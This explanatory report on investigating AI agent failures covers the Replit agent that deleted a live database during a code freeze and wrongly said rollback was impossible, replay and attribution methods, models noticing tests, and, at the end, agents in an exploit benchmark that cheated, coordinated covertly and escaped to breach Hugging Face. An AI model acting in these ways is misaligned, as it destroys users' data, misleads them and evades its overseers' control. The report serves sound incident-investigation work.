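Outsiders had little evidence to work from after Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin posted screenshots of his chats with the agent on X, and other outlets quoted the same exchanges. The AI Incident Database's entry, *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze*, includes one of these reports. Because these accounts share the same few screenshots, they are not independent evidence.

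The agent's explanation became the best-known part of the story. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked to score its behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a data catastrophe scale. It wrote these answers after the deletion, in reply to an angry user's questions, so they are weaker evidence of why it deleted the data than any reasoning it wrote beforehand.

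At least one of the agent's statements was wrong. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr's own account mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may not have known its statement was false. Many people took the statement as a lie, and SaaStr's account also calls it one.

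The recovery could have destroyed evidence. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback discarded later database changes and the AI's conversation context. Public accounts do not establish whether this happened in Lemkin's case. An investigator would want copies of the database changes and the conversation context before anyone restored the app.

The most useful information came from the people involved. SaaStr said the biggest problem was the use of a single database for both testing and live data, an arrangement its team had never imagined. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and announced that Replit would separate the development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the production database.

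NDTV reports that Masad also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", and Fast Company published an article with his account within days. But no full transcript or technical postmortem appears to be public. SaaStr says that Lemkin's team had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. After more than 100 hours of work, compaction could have removed those warnings from the context, or the model could have had them and acted anyway. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, although the logged context of a single model call might show whether the warnings were still there.

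Even if Replit published everything the agent read and wrote, the transcript would not show why the company had let testing and live data share a database, whether its engineers had objected, or whether earlier customers had lost data in the same way. Investigators would have to ask Replit's staff and read the company's records.

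## What if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model?

A complete log is of limited use if nobody can still run the model it recorded. The provider of a hosted model can change much of the system around the weights without telling its customers, so a rerun may give a misleading failure rate. Providers also often withdraw a model within a year or two, which may make a rerun impossible.

### What a model's name guarantees

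Suppose the invented shop's log identified the model only by a product name. That name might be an *alias*, which the provider redirects to newer models. Google Cloud, for example, describes "auto-updated" aliases for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version. If the shop's agent used such an alias in July, the same request in September might reach a different model.

A *snapshot* avoids this problem because it is one fixed version of a model, with its own ID. The ID often but not always includes a date. Anthropic says claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, whereas Google used the similar-looking gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, so an investigator has to look up what the name meant on the day of the incident.

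Even a model snapshot guarantees only that the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers (filters that check for dangerous content) and sampling logic can change while the model ID does not. It says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely reason if a stable ID starts to behave differently.

| What the provider can change | Does a snapshot fix it? |
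|---|---|
| The model behind a product name | Yes |
| The system prompt | No, but developers who call the model directly write their own |
| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | No, but developers can set some of them in each request |
| Safety filters | No |
| Routing between servers or models | No |
| Numerical precision | Partly: the stored weights should stay the same, but servers might calculate with fewer digits |
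| Serving code, including sampling | No |

Any of these changes could mislead the shop's investigator. If the provider added a filter in August that blocks commands to delete tables, 100 reruns in September would produce no deletions, and the July accident would look like a fluke even though the model's tendency to delete the table hadn't changed.

### The faults of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's customers complained that its Claude models had become worse. The company traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure, which InfoQ (2025) describes:

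- *Routing error.* From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer contexts. The error initially affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A change in how Anthropic balanced the load on its servers then made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- *Corrupted output.* A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused errors as the models generated tokens. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
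- *Compiler bug.* A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip. A hidden bug in the one for TPUs disrupted the step that picks out the most probable tokens, and this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident record, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), later added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

A customer's risk depended on the date, the model and the route the request took. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, for example, the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. An investigator who reran a failed Sonnet 4 session through Vertex would almost certainly not have reproduced the error, even with the right snapshot and complete context.

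Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final answer can give full marks to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it. The shop's agent would have had no chance to correct its mistake, because it had deleted the table.

Anthropic also says its privacy controls slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. The controls protect people who never agreed to have their chats read, and weakening them for everyone would sacrifice a lot of privacy for faster debugging. A customer who wants a failure investigated can help by sending the transcript.

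### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Anthropic published a similar postmortem in April 2026, after six weeks of complaints about Claude Code. This time the faults were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

| Period | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Faster answers, but users found the agent less intelligent |
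| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | The agent became forgetful and repeated itself |
| April 16 to April 20 | The system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and most final answers to 100 | Worse coding |

Anthropic says that none of this affected its API, which developers use to call the models directly. An investigator who resampled a bad Claude Code session through the API, with the same snapshot but a different harness, could therefore have missed all three changes.

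The reasoning bug was particularly hard to reproduce. It had passed human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests, and it appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also hampered Anthropic's engineers. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when the engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An investigator needs to know about experiments like these because a company's staff may use different software from its customers.

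Anthropic found the problem with the system prompt through counterfactual reruns, removing one line at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than it had before release. In one evaluation, the prompt's word limits lowered the score by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline, so detecting it depended on the choice of test. The engineers also reran an automated code review on the changes that had introduced the reasoning bug. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

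This is good evidence that replay helps a provider that has every old version of its software. But outsiders cannot check most of the account, and Anthropic does not estimate how much each change contributed to the complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that some users doubted the explanation, and that an executive at the chipmaker AMD was among those who had complained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users also objected to unannounced prompt changes and to Claude Code passing some tasks to a cheaper model.

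### How an outsider can detect a change

A customer can often detect a change without the provider's help by asking the model the same questions before and after a given date. Sampling makes answers vary even when the model stays the same, so the customer needs to collect many answers each time and test whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

Imagine that the shop asked its model 200 times in July to name a fruit in one word, and did the same in September:

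| Answer | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 120 | 90 |
| Mango | 60 | 80 |
| Banana | 20 | 30 |

If nothing had changed, the best guess for each month would be the average of the two counts: 105 apples, 70 mangoes and 25 bananas. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the real counts are from these. For each of the six counts, it squares the difference from the average and divides by the average, then adds up the results:

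χ² = 2 × (15²/105 + 10²/70 + 5²/25) ≈ 9.1

With three possible answers, chance alone would produce a value this high only about 1% of the time, so the shop would have fairly good evidence that something had changed. But if it ran the test every day, it should expect three or four false alarms a year at that threshold.

Counting doesn't work for long answers, because almost every one is different. Instead, the shop could score how similar each pair of answers is. If two July answers are usually more alike than a July answer and a September answer, the distribution has probably changed. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the shop can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and see how often the piles differ as much as the real sets do.

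The smaller the change, the more calls the shop needs to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "mango" answers from 30% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, it would need about 160 calls in each set. For a rise from 30% to 31%, it would need about 33,000 in each set. A fault like Anthropic's routing error in early August, which affected 0.8% of requests, cannot change the frequency of any answer by more than 0.8 percentage points, so a simple frequency test would probably miss it. Obvious gibberish is easier to catch. If a fault produced it in 0.8% of requests at random, about 375 calls would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

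The choice of question also matters, because a model's answers about fruit may stay the same while its tendency to delete tables changes. A better test for an agent like the shop's would use realistic database tasks on a disposable copy and count how often the agent checks the rows before it deletes anything. Spreading the calls over several days would also help, since rounding can vary with the load on the server.

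This method can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was the weights, a filter or the serving code. It also needs answers collected before the change. If the shop never collected any, its ordinary logs might serve as a substitute. The investigator could resend the contexts of 1,000 routine model calls from July and compare the resulting mix of actions with the mix in the log, although some older settings, such as the temperature, may no longer work.

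### How long a model stays available

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. For example, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as announced for retirement on September 30, 2026 and withdrawn on November 30, 14 months after the date in the model's ID. An inquiry into an accident with Sonnet 4.5 could easily have outlasted the model if it took as long as a typical NTSB investigation. Anthropic has also retired all five models that the faults of August 2025 affected.

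OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-5 and o3 received six months' notice and are due to shut down on December 11, 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received only three months, although they do not look like specialised variants.

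A provider may withdraw a model from its consumer app much sooner. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, but kept the model in its API. After that, someone investigating a harmful ChatGPT conversation could still have called GPT-4o through the API, but without ChatGPT's system prompt and filters.

On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch. It can retire a model on shorter notice if the model has security or compliance problems, and OpenAI makes a similar exception for safety. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they apply to the models investigators are most likely to want to rerun.

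An investigator may still be able to use a model after its provider has withdrawn it. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages, so a model that Anthropic has withdrawn may still be available there, though on different infrastructure. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. These options depend on a commercial agreement, and an investigator has no right to them.

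### Stored weights and who may run them

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. They did not include accident investigation, but keeping the weights removes one obstacle to it, because nobody can recreate them exactly once the last copy is gone.

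Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights does not give outsiders the right to run them. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi considered the promise better than anything he had seen from other AI labs, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve access.

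Anthropic has since made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paid users of its chat app and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally, but doesn't promise the same for other models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 mainly because of its character and popularity, so an investigator can't count on a similar exception for the model in their case.

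Running an old model for one investigation should be much cheaper than keeping it available to the public. The provider could load the weights onto a few servers, run the investigator's tests for a week and shut the servers down. Investigators would not need the weights, which are valuable trade secrets, but they would need to choose the tests and see all the results. The provider would also have to keep the old serving software, filters and settings, which Anthropic's commitment does not mention. For example, rerunning Sonnet 4 on properly working servers would not reproduce the errors its customers saw in August 2025.

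If the shop had run its agent on an open-weight model and kept the files, no provider could withdraw or alter its copy. The shop could also calculate a *hash* of the files, a short code that changes if anything in them changes, and use it to prove later that the copy was the same. It would still have to keep the matching software and have suitable hardware. If it paid another company to host the model, that company could change the precision or the serving code, but the shop could compare the hosted model's answers with those from its own copy.

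### Preserve the evidence or fix the system?

The US regulation *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* (49 CFR 830.10, eCFR) requires aircraft wreckage to be preserved for the NTSB. People may move it only to the extent necessary to rescue someone, protect the wreckage from further damage or protect the public from injury. Where possible, they must first record its original position and condition with sketches, notes and photographs.

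The EU's restriction on altering a high-risk AI system after a serious incident is weaker. The provider has to inform the authorities first, but does not need their permission and does not have to keep a copy of the original system. The European Commission's *Article 73* page shows that the same provision also requires the provider to investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action.

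Article 73 limits investigations that alter the system, but it is not entirely clear whether this restriction covers an ordinary repair. A provider might argue that an urgent patch is not an investigation, but the same paragraph requires the investigation to include corrective action. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance as prohibiting changes during the investigation that could affect later analysis, unless the authorities have been informed.

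The amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays the rules for classifying high-risk systems but does not name Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, treats that duty as delayed to the same dates as the logging duties.

There are strong reasons to fix a dangerous system at once. If a medical AI system is recommending the wrong dose, its provider should not leave it running so that investigators can study it. If a hosted model has a flaw that affects thousands of businesses, each day of delay may cause more accidents like the shop's. A strict ban on changes could also discourage providers from reporting incidents, since they couldn't fix the product after reporting one.

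A preserved copy would largely resolve this conflict. Engineers cannot repair a crashed aircraft without disturbing the wreckage, but a provider can save an identical copy of its software before repairing the live version. In the shop's case, someone would first cut off the agent's access to the database, which stops the harm without altering the model. The provider would save the model's weights, serving software, filters and routing settings. Instead of copying the weights, it could record their hash and guarantee to keep them. The shop would save its harness, the agent's files and memories, and the database with its backups, after which both could change their live systems freely.

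Saving the copy must not delay an emergency stop. *Evidence Preservation (Art. 73(6))*, a compliance guide, recommends capturing the system's state before or at the moment of shutdown, using scripts that start automatically after a critical alert. The operator has to prepare these scripts in advance, and they capture the system as it is when the alert occurs. The shop's agent reported success, so an alert might not have come until a customer complained.

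A copy also creates risks, because it may contain personal data and thieves could steal the weights of a dangerous model. A provider could limit both risks by keeping the copy encrypted and running it only on computers with no outside connection. These precautions would be especially important for a highly capable model that has already escaped a test environment, such as the one in the Hugging Face breach, which has since been deactivated.

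A high-risk product often relies on another company's model, which complicates the legal duty. If a firm sells hiring software that calls a hosted model, Article 73 restricts the firm as the provider of the high-risk system, but it does not clearly prevent the model's provider from updating a filter or retiring the model after an incident. The firm could ask for a preservation clause in its contract. A large customer might get one, but an online shop probably would not.

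## How does an investigator get from a rerun to a cause?

An investigator who has the log, the context and the original model can reproduce a failure, but that doesn't explain it. If the invented shop's agent deletes the customer table in one rerun out of five, the accident was not a fluke, but the investigator still doesn't know whether the note, the request or the password caused it. To show that something was a cause, they have to vary it and see whether the failure rate changes. Fritz Hager did this at Tyler when he told AECL's engineer to type faster.

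### Measuring an effect

As with the false line in the setup note, the effect of any suspected factor is the failure rate with it minus the rate without it. Suppose the investigator suspects the engineer's request to "clean up the test data" because it didn't name any tables. They run the agent 200 times from the start with the original request, and it deletes the customer table in 40 runs (20%). They run it another 200 times with a request that lists the tables to delete, and it deletes the customer table in 6 (3%). The estimated effect of the ambiguous request is 17 percentage points.

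Some of that difference could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment, is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 11 to 23 points. The ambiguous wording almost certainly raised the risk, though the investigator can't say by exactly how much.

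Ten runs of each version would have been far too few. A likely result would have been two deletions with the original request and none with the clearer one. Even if the wording made no difference, two deletions would both fall among the original-request runs by chance almost a quarter of the time.

The shop's owner might ask whether a clearer request would have prevented this particular deletion. The clear request still led to six deletions, so at most about six of the 40 would have happened anyway, and at least about 34, or 85%, would not have happened without the ambiguous wording. A clearer request would therefore probably have saved the table, but nobody can know whether the logged run was one of the exceptions.

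Testing many factors creates false alarms. If the investigator removes 20 harmless lines from the context one at a time and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one will look important by chance. A simple safeguard is to retest any line that looks important with a fresh batch of reruns.

### Choosing what to change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change the history an agent sees. Applied to the shop's setup note, each would answer a different question:

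- *Correct the false line.* This tests whether the error mattered.
- *Keep the words but change their source*, for example by moving them from the file to the engineer's message. This tests whether the agent believed the line because of where it came from. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, changing only the apparent source of a wrong claim raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.
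- *Replace the note with harmless text of the same length.* This tests whether any long document would have had the same effect.
- *Insert the false line into a run that went well.* This tests whether the line can turn a safe run into a deletion.

The result also depends on where the rerun starts. If the investigator rewords the request but keeps logged steps 2 to 29, the agent reaches step 30 having already acted on the ambiguous version, so the rerun measures only the wording's effect from step 30 on. Rerunning the agent from the start with the new wording measures the full effect.

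An edited history can also contradict the state of the database. Suppose the agent emptied another table at step 20. If the investigator removes that step from the history but doesn't undo its effect on the database, the agent will find the table empty and have no record of emptying it. Its response to that mismatch is poor evidence about the original run.

Hidden state can make even an unedited copy unreliable, as it did in Liu and Lu's tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed script. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the random-number generator's position, and saving it too removed the mismatches. An investigator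 who compares copies only with each other would miss this kind of fault. The mismatches never changed the script's final result, but nobody has measured whether they would change what a model does.

### When the failure is rare

If the agent deletes the table in only 1 of 10,000 runs, the investigator needs about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, because the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is 0.9999ⁿ. For any rare failure, the number of reruns needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Measuring how much a factor changes such a small rate takes many more reruns.

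Starting reruns closer to the failure can make it practical to reproduce. Suppose the agent opens the old note in 1 of 100 runs, and deletes the table in 1 of 100 of those runs. An investigator who starts each rerun just after the agent opens the note needs only about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. Starting just before step 30 also lets the model reach the decision to delete the table in one call instead of 30.

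A rate measured from a late starting point applies only to runs that reach that point. To find the overall risk, the investigator has to multiply that rate by the chance of reaching the point, and estimating that chance requires a separate set of runs from the beginning. Runs that start late also can't show why the agent opened the old note.

### Finding the step that mattered

An early mistake may become visible only much later, as in Huo and colleagues' example of a wrong decision at step 7 that shows up at step 50. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* is a tool for finding such decisions. For each step, it keeps the earlier actions as logged, lets the model decide again at that step, and runs the agent forward many times. It then compares the failure rate with the original outcome. The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

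If the investigator resamples step 5, the agent also makes every later decision again, including the one at step 30. Even if step 5 was irrelevant, it would seem to matter, because the agent gets another chance not to delete the table. Shah therefore picks the latest step where resampling still makes a clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment. For the shop, this would be step 30, since no later decision can prevent the deletion. The rule identifies where the outcome became fixed, but the false information arrived at step 12, so the investigator would still need to change the note.

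Sometimes two mistakes do harm only in combination. Suppose the shop permanently loses its data only if the agent skips a backup at step 20 and deletes the table at step 30, and that each mistake independently recurs in 30% of reruns. With both actions fixed as logged, the loss is certain. Resampling both cuts the risk to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they account for 91 percentage points. Resampling only one cuts the risk to 30%, a drop of 70 points. Adding the two separate drops would give 140 points, which is impossible because the risk can't fall by more than 100.

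*Causal Agent Replay* divides the total using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the investigator could resample the steps. Resampling the backup decision first lowers the risk by 70 points, from 100% to 30%. Resampling it second lowers the risk by 21 points, from 30% to 9%. Its share is therefore

(70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points

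and the deletion's share is the same. Shah tested the tool on a small artificial model with this structure. It estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. In another artificial test it correctly identified the one decisive step out of three.

These tests show that the arithmetic works when the right answer is already known. They are weak evidence about real agents, because Shah demonstrated the tool only with simulated tools that had no lasting effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that *Causal Agent Replay* gives no figure for how closely its restored runs match live ones.

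### Did the repair work, or was the agent lucky?

A failed agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Luan and colleagues measured how often this happens in 536 failures by teams of AI agents on web tasks. When they ran a task again from the beginning, at temperature zero, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. When they replayed the log up to the failing step and ran the agents live from there, it recurred 81% of the time. The gap was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps, and about 26 when it covered nine or more.

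They then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Ask the agents to reflect on their failed answer, then run again | 3 | 4.3% |
| Have a separate agent criticise the answer, then run again | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene once at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene once at a suspicious step, with advice about the apparent problem | 1 | 20.2% |

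Someone who tested only the reflection method might have credited it with repairing 4.3% of the failures, but simply trying again repaired more. Chance also turned successes into failures. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

The targeted intervention clearly worked better than trying again, but it combined a well-chosen step with helpful advice, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Good advice might also help an agent finish a task without correcting what originally went wrong.

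A rerun can produce the accepted answer even when the fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. In one rerun they still didn't obtain the records, but they gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns.

A failed run can succeed by luck when it is rerun. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's original action, as a placebo, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Most of the 13 models they tested proposed a better email, and four or five of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its five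 continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the original refund. Five continuations each give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that this correction made matters worse.

### Can a model find the mistake by reading the log?

Reruns take time and computing power, so researchers have also tried to identify the decisive step from the transcript alone, which they call *failure attribution*. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They define a decisive error as one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest if there are several.

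The definition is counterfactual, but people chose the correct labels by reading logs. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best automatic methods in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *CatchBench* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as judges. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step used the results of earlier ones before choosing the decisive error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained specialised programs on failures with known answers.

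| Source | Failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, natural failures | 14.2% |
| *CatchBench*, with GPT-5.5 | Part of Who&When, natural failures | 45.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, natural failures | 52.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 90.9% |
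| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 91.4% |

The scores above 80% all come from Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted an error into each run. Duan and colleagues' method found 90.9% of those errors but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in TraceElephant's natural failures. Inserted errors may stand out more from the surrounding text, and TraceElephant has far fewer examples to train on. 52.7% is a better guide than 91.4% to how well a method would work on a real accident. Newer models account for part of the improvement since 2025. When Deng and colleagues reran the original methods with 2026 models, the best method found 37.5% of the decisive steps.

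A high score can also come from a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. The shortcut works much less well for repairing failures. Canale and Soulis let GPT-6.1 Sol choose which step to correct, and its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points over the placebo. When they required it to correct the last step instead, the gain was 28 points.

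Agreeing with other readers also doesn't guarantee a good repair. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models chose in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but its corrections ranked eighth of 13.

Analysing the same runs again may give a different answer. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), an automatic analyser examined the same set of runs in twelve calls. One failure involved an agent that had used an outdated company filing. In seven calls the analyser recommended fixing the prompt, in three the architecture, in two a tool's description and in one the coordination of the steps (some calls gave two answers). An investigator who made only one call would not have seen this disagreement.

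Reading many logs doesn't solve the problem either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services. But the benchmark's designers had put the attack in such responses in 84.6% of the tasks, so the finding isn't evidence that these responses are especially dangerous.

Failure attribution is still useful for deciding where to begin. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of the Who&When cases, so it could narrow a long log to a few steps to test with reruns. Attribution is also becoming more efficient. The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) slightly beat the most accurate rival methods in the paper's main tests while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

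### Examining the model's internal states

Recomputation recovers the internal states behind the delete command almost exactly, so an investigator can decide after the accident which internal numbers to examine, at any point in the text. Investigators can't get this kind of evidence from a wreck, and a flight recorder stores only the measurements its designers chose in advance.

Those numbers come without labels, so the investigator has to work out what they represent. One way is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. In the shop's case, the investigator would collect many contexts in which a table clearly holds either real customers or test data, record the model's states for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They would then apply the probe to the states at step 30. If it indicated real customers, the model probably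 had the information it needed and deleted the table anyway. The training examples should include real customer tables with misleading names, or the probe might only learn to detect the word "test".

A probe can show that information was present, but not that it influenced the action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that researchers who study the insides of models already argue that claims about influence need an intervention. The investigator could weaken or strengthen the "real customers" pattern in the model's states without changing the text, then measure whether the deletion rate changes. They should also disturb an unrelated pattern by the same amount, since any interference might change the model's behaviour.

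The internal states have to come from the model that failed, so outsiders would usually depend on the provider to recompute them and report the results honestly. Jin and colleagues also use internal states, but theirs come from a separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, as it reads the finished log. These states can help locate a suspicious step, but they contain no direct evidence of what the failed agent represented.

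### Two causes that are each enough

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause completely. Suppose the shop's table also had a misleading name, "test_customers", and that either the name or the note was enough to mislead the agent:

| What the agent sees | Deletion rate |
|---|---|
| False note and misleading name | 30% |
| False note only | 30% |
| Misleading name only | 30% |
| Neither | 2% |

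If the investigator corrects only the note or changes only the name, the deletion rate stays at 30%. They might conclude that neither mattered, although correcting both would prevent almost every deletion. The Shapley value would assign 14 points to each, which is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but the shop could wrongly expect a benefit from fixing just one. Shah's published tests do not cover this situation.

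Testing every combination of suspected factors soon requires a very large number of reruns. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations, which would take more than 200,000 reruns at 200 each. An investigator can instead remove each factor alone, then remove all ten and put each one back alone. The first set of tests finds factors that are necessary for the failure, and the second finds those that are sufficient by themselves. With the two baselines, this takes 22 versions and 4,400 reruns. It can miss more complicated combinations, such as a failure that needs any two of three factors.

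This kind of analysis will not isolate a cause for every failure. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents that, where feasible, reruns failures while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the tests cannot isolate a cause, the system keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Incident reports should allow the same answer, especially since investigators who are required to name one root cause may name a false one.

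### When the model may notice the test

If a model detects that it is in an experiment, it may act more carefully than it did in the accident, and the investigator would then underestimate the failure rate. The risk depends on how the rerun begins. If the investigator resends the exact context from step 30 to the same model on the same system, the first new output has the same probabilities as the original because the input is identical. New signs of an experiment can appear only afterwards, for example when a query to a copied database returns obviously fake customers.

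Edits can also reveal to the model that it is in an experiment. If the investigator corrects the note at step 12 but the agent's logged reasoning at step 15 still quotes the old version, the model may detect the contradiction. A case rebuilt from news reports is even riskier because its whole context is artificial.

The investigator can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though finding none is weak evidence that it didn't notice. A better check is to make the copy more realistic, with plausible invented names and orders, and see whether the deletion rate changes. If it does, the earlier results may have been due more to the unrealistic copy than to whatever caused the accident.

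### Causes in training

Every experiment on the shop's agent so far has used the finished model. Reruns can show that the model tends to delete tables before checking them, but not why it learned to do this. Perhaps its training rewarded it for finishing quickly, or included many examples in which careless deletions did no harm.

To test such an explanation directly, the developer would have to retrain the model without the suspected examples and measure the deletion rate in the same situations. This could be extremely expensive for a large model. One retrained model might not settle the question, because chance in training can make two models behave differently even when they are trained on the same data. Ideally, the developer would train several models with the examples and several without, then compare the groups. Rerunning a single retrained model ten thousand times would measure that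 model's behaviour very precisely, but would still provide evidence from only one retraining.

Tests that take less computation can narrow the search. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, an investigator could give each copy the shop's logged context and find out when deletion became common. This would point to a stage of training, though not to particular training examples. The developer could also repeat only the last stage, or run the experiment on a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the original model.

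*CARE* points out that the absence of similar examples from the training data does not by itself explain a model's error. Errors can also come from several changes combined, which are harder to test. OpenAI suspected that several changes had together made GPT-4o flattering. Testing every combination of four changes would require 16 versions of the model, even with one training run for each.

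## What could the investigators of the Hugging Face incident replay?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could read most of what the agents had written, but they could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down a few days before they arrived. They therefore worked by reviewing an enormous volume of the agents' recorded text. OpenAI itself replayed a few parts of the incident, mainly to test its safeguards.

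### What happened in July 2026

The incident began with a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to measure what its models could do without them. It gave each agent its own isolated virtual computer.

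The main outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that an internal service for installing software also let them leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

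The agents also found a way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. They collected login credentials that the company's users had accidentally exposed, then exploited unknown flaws in its systems. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into its production servers and downloaded private data and code.

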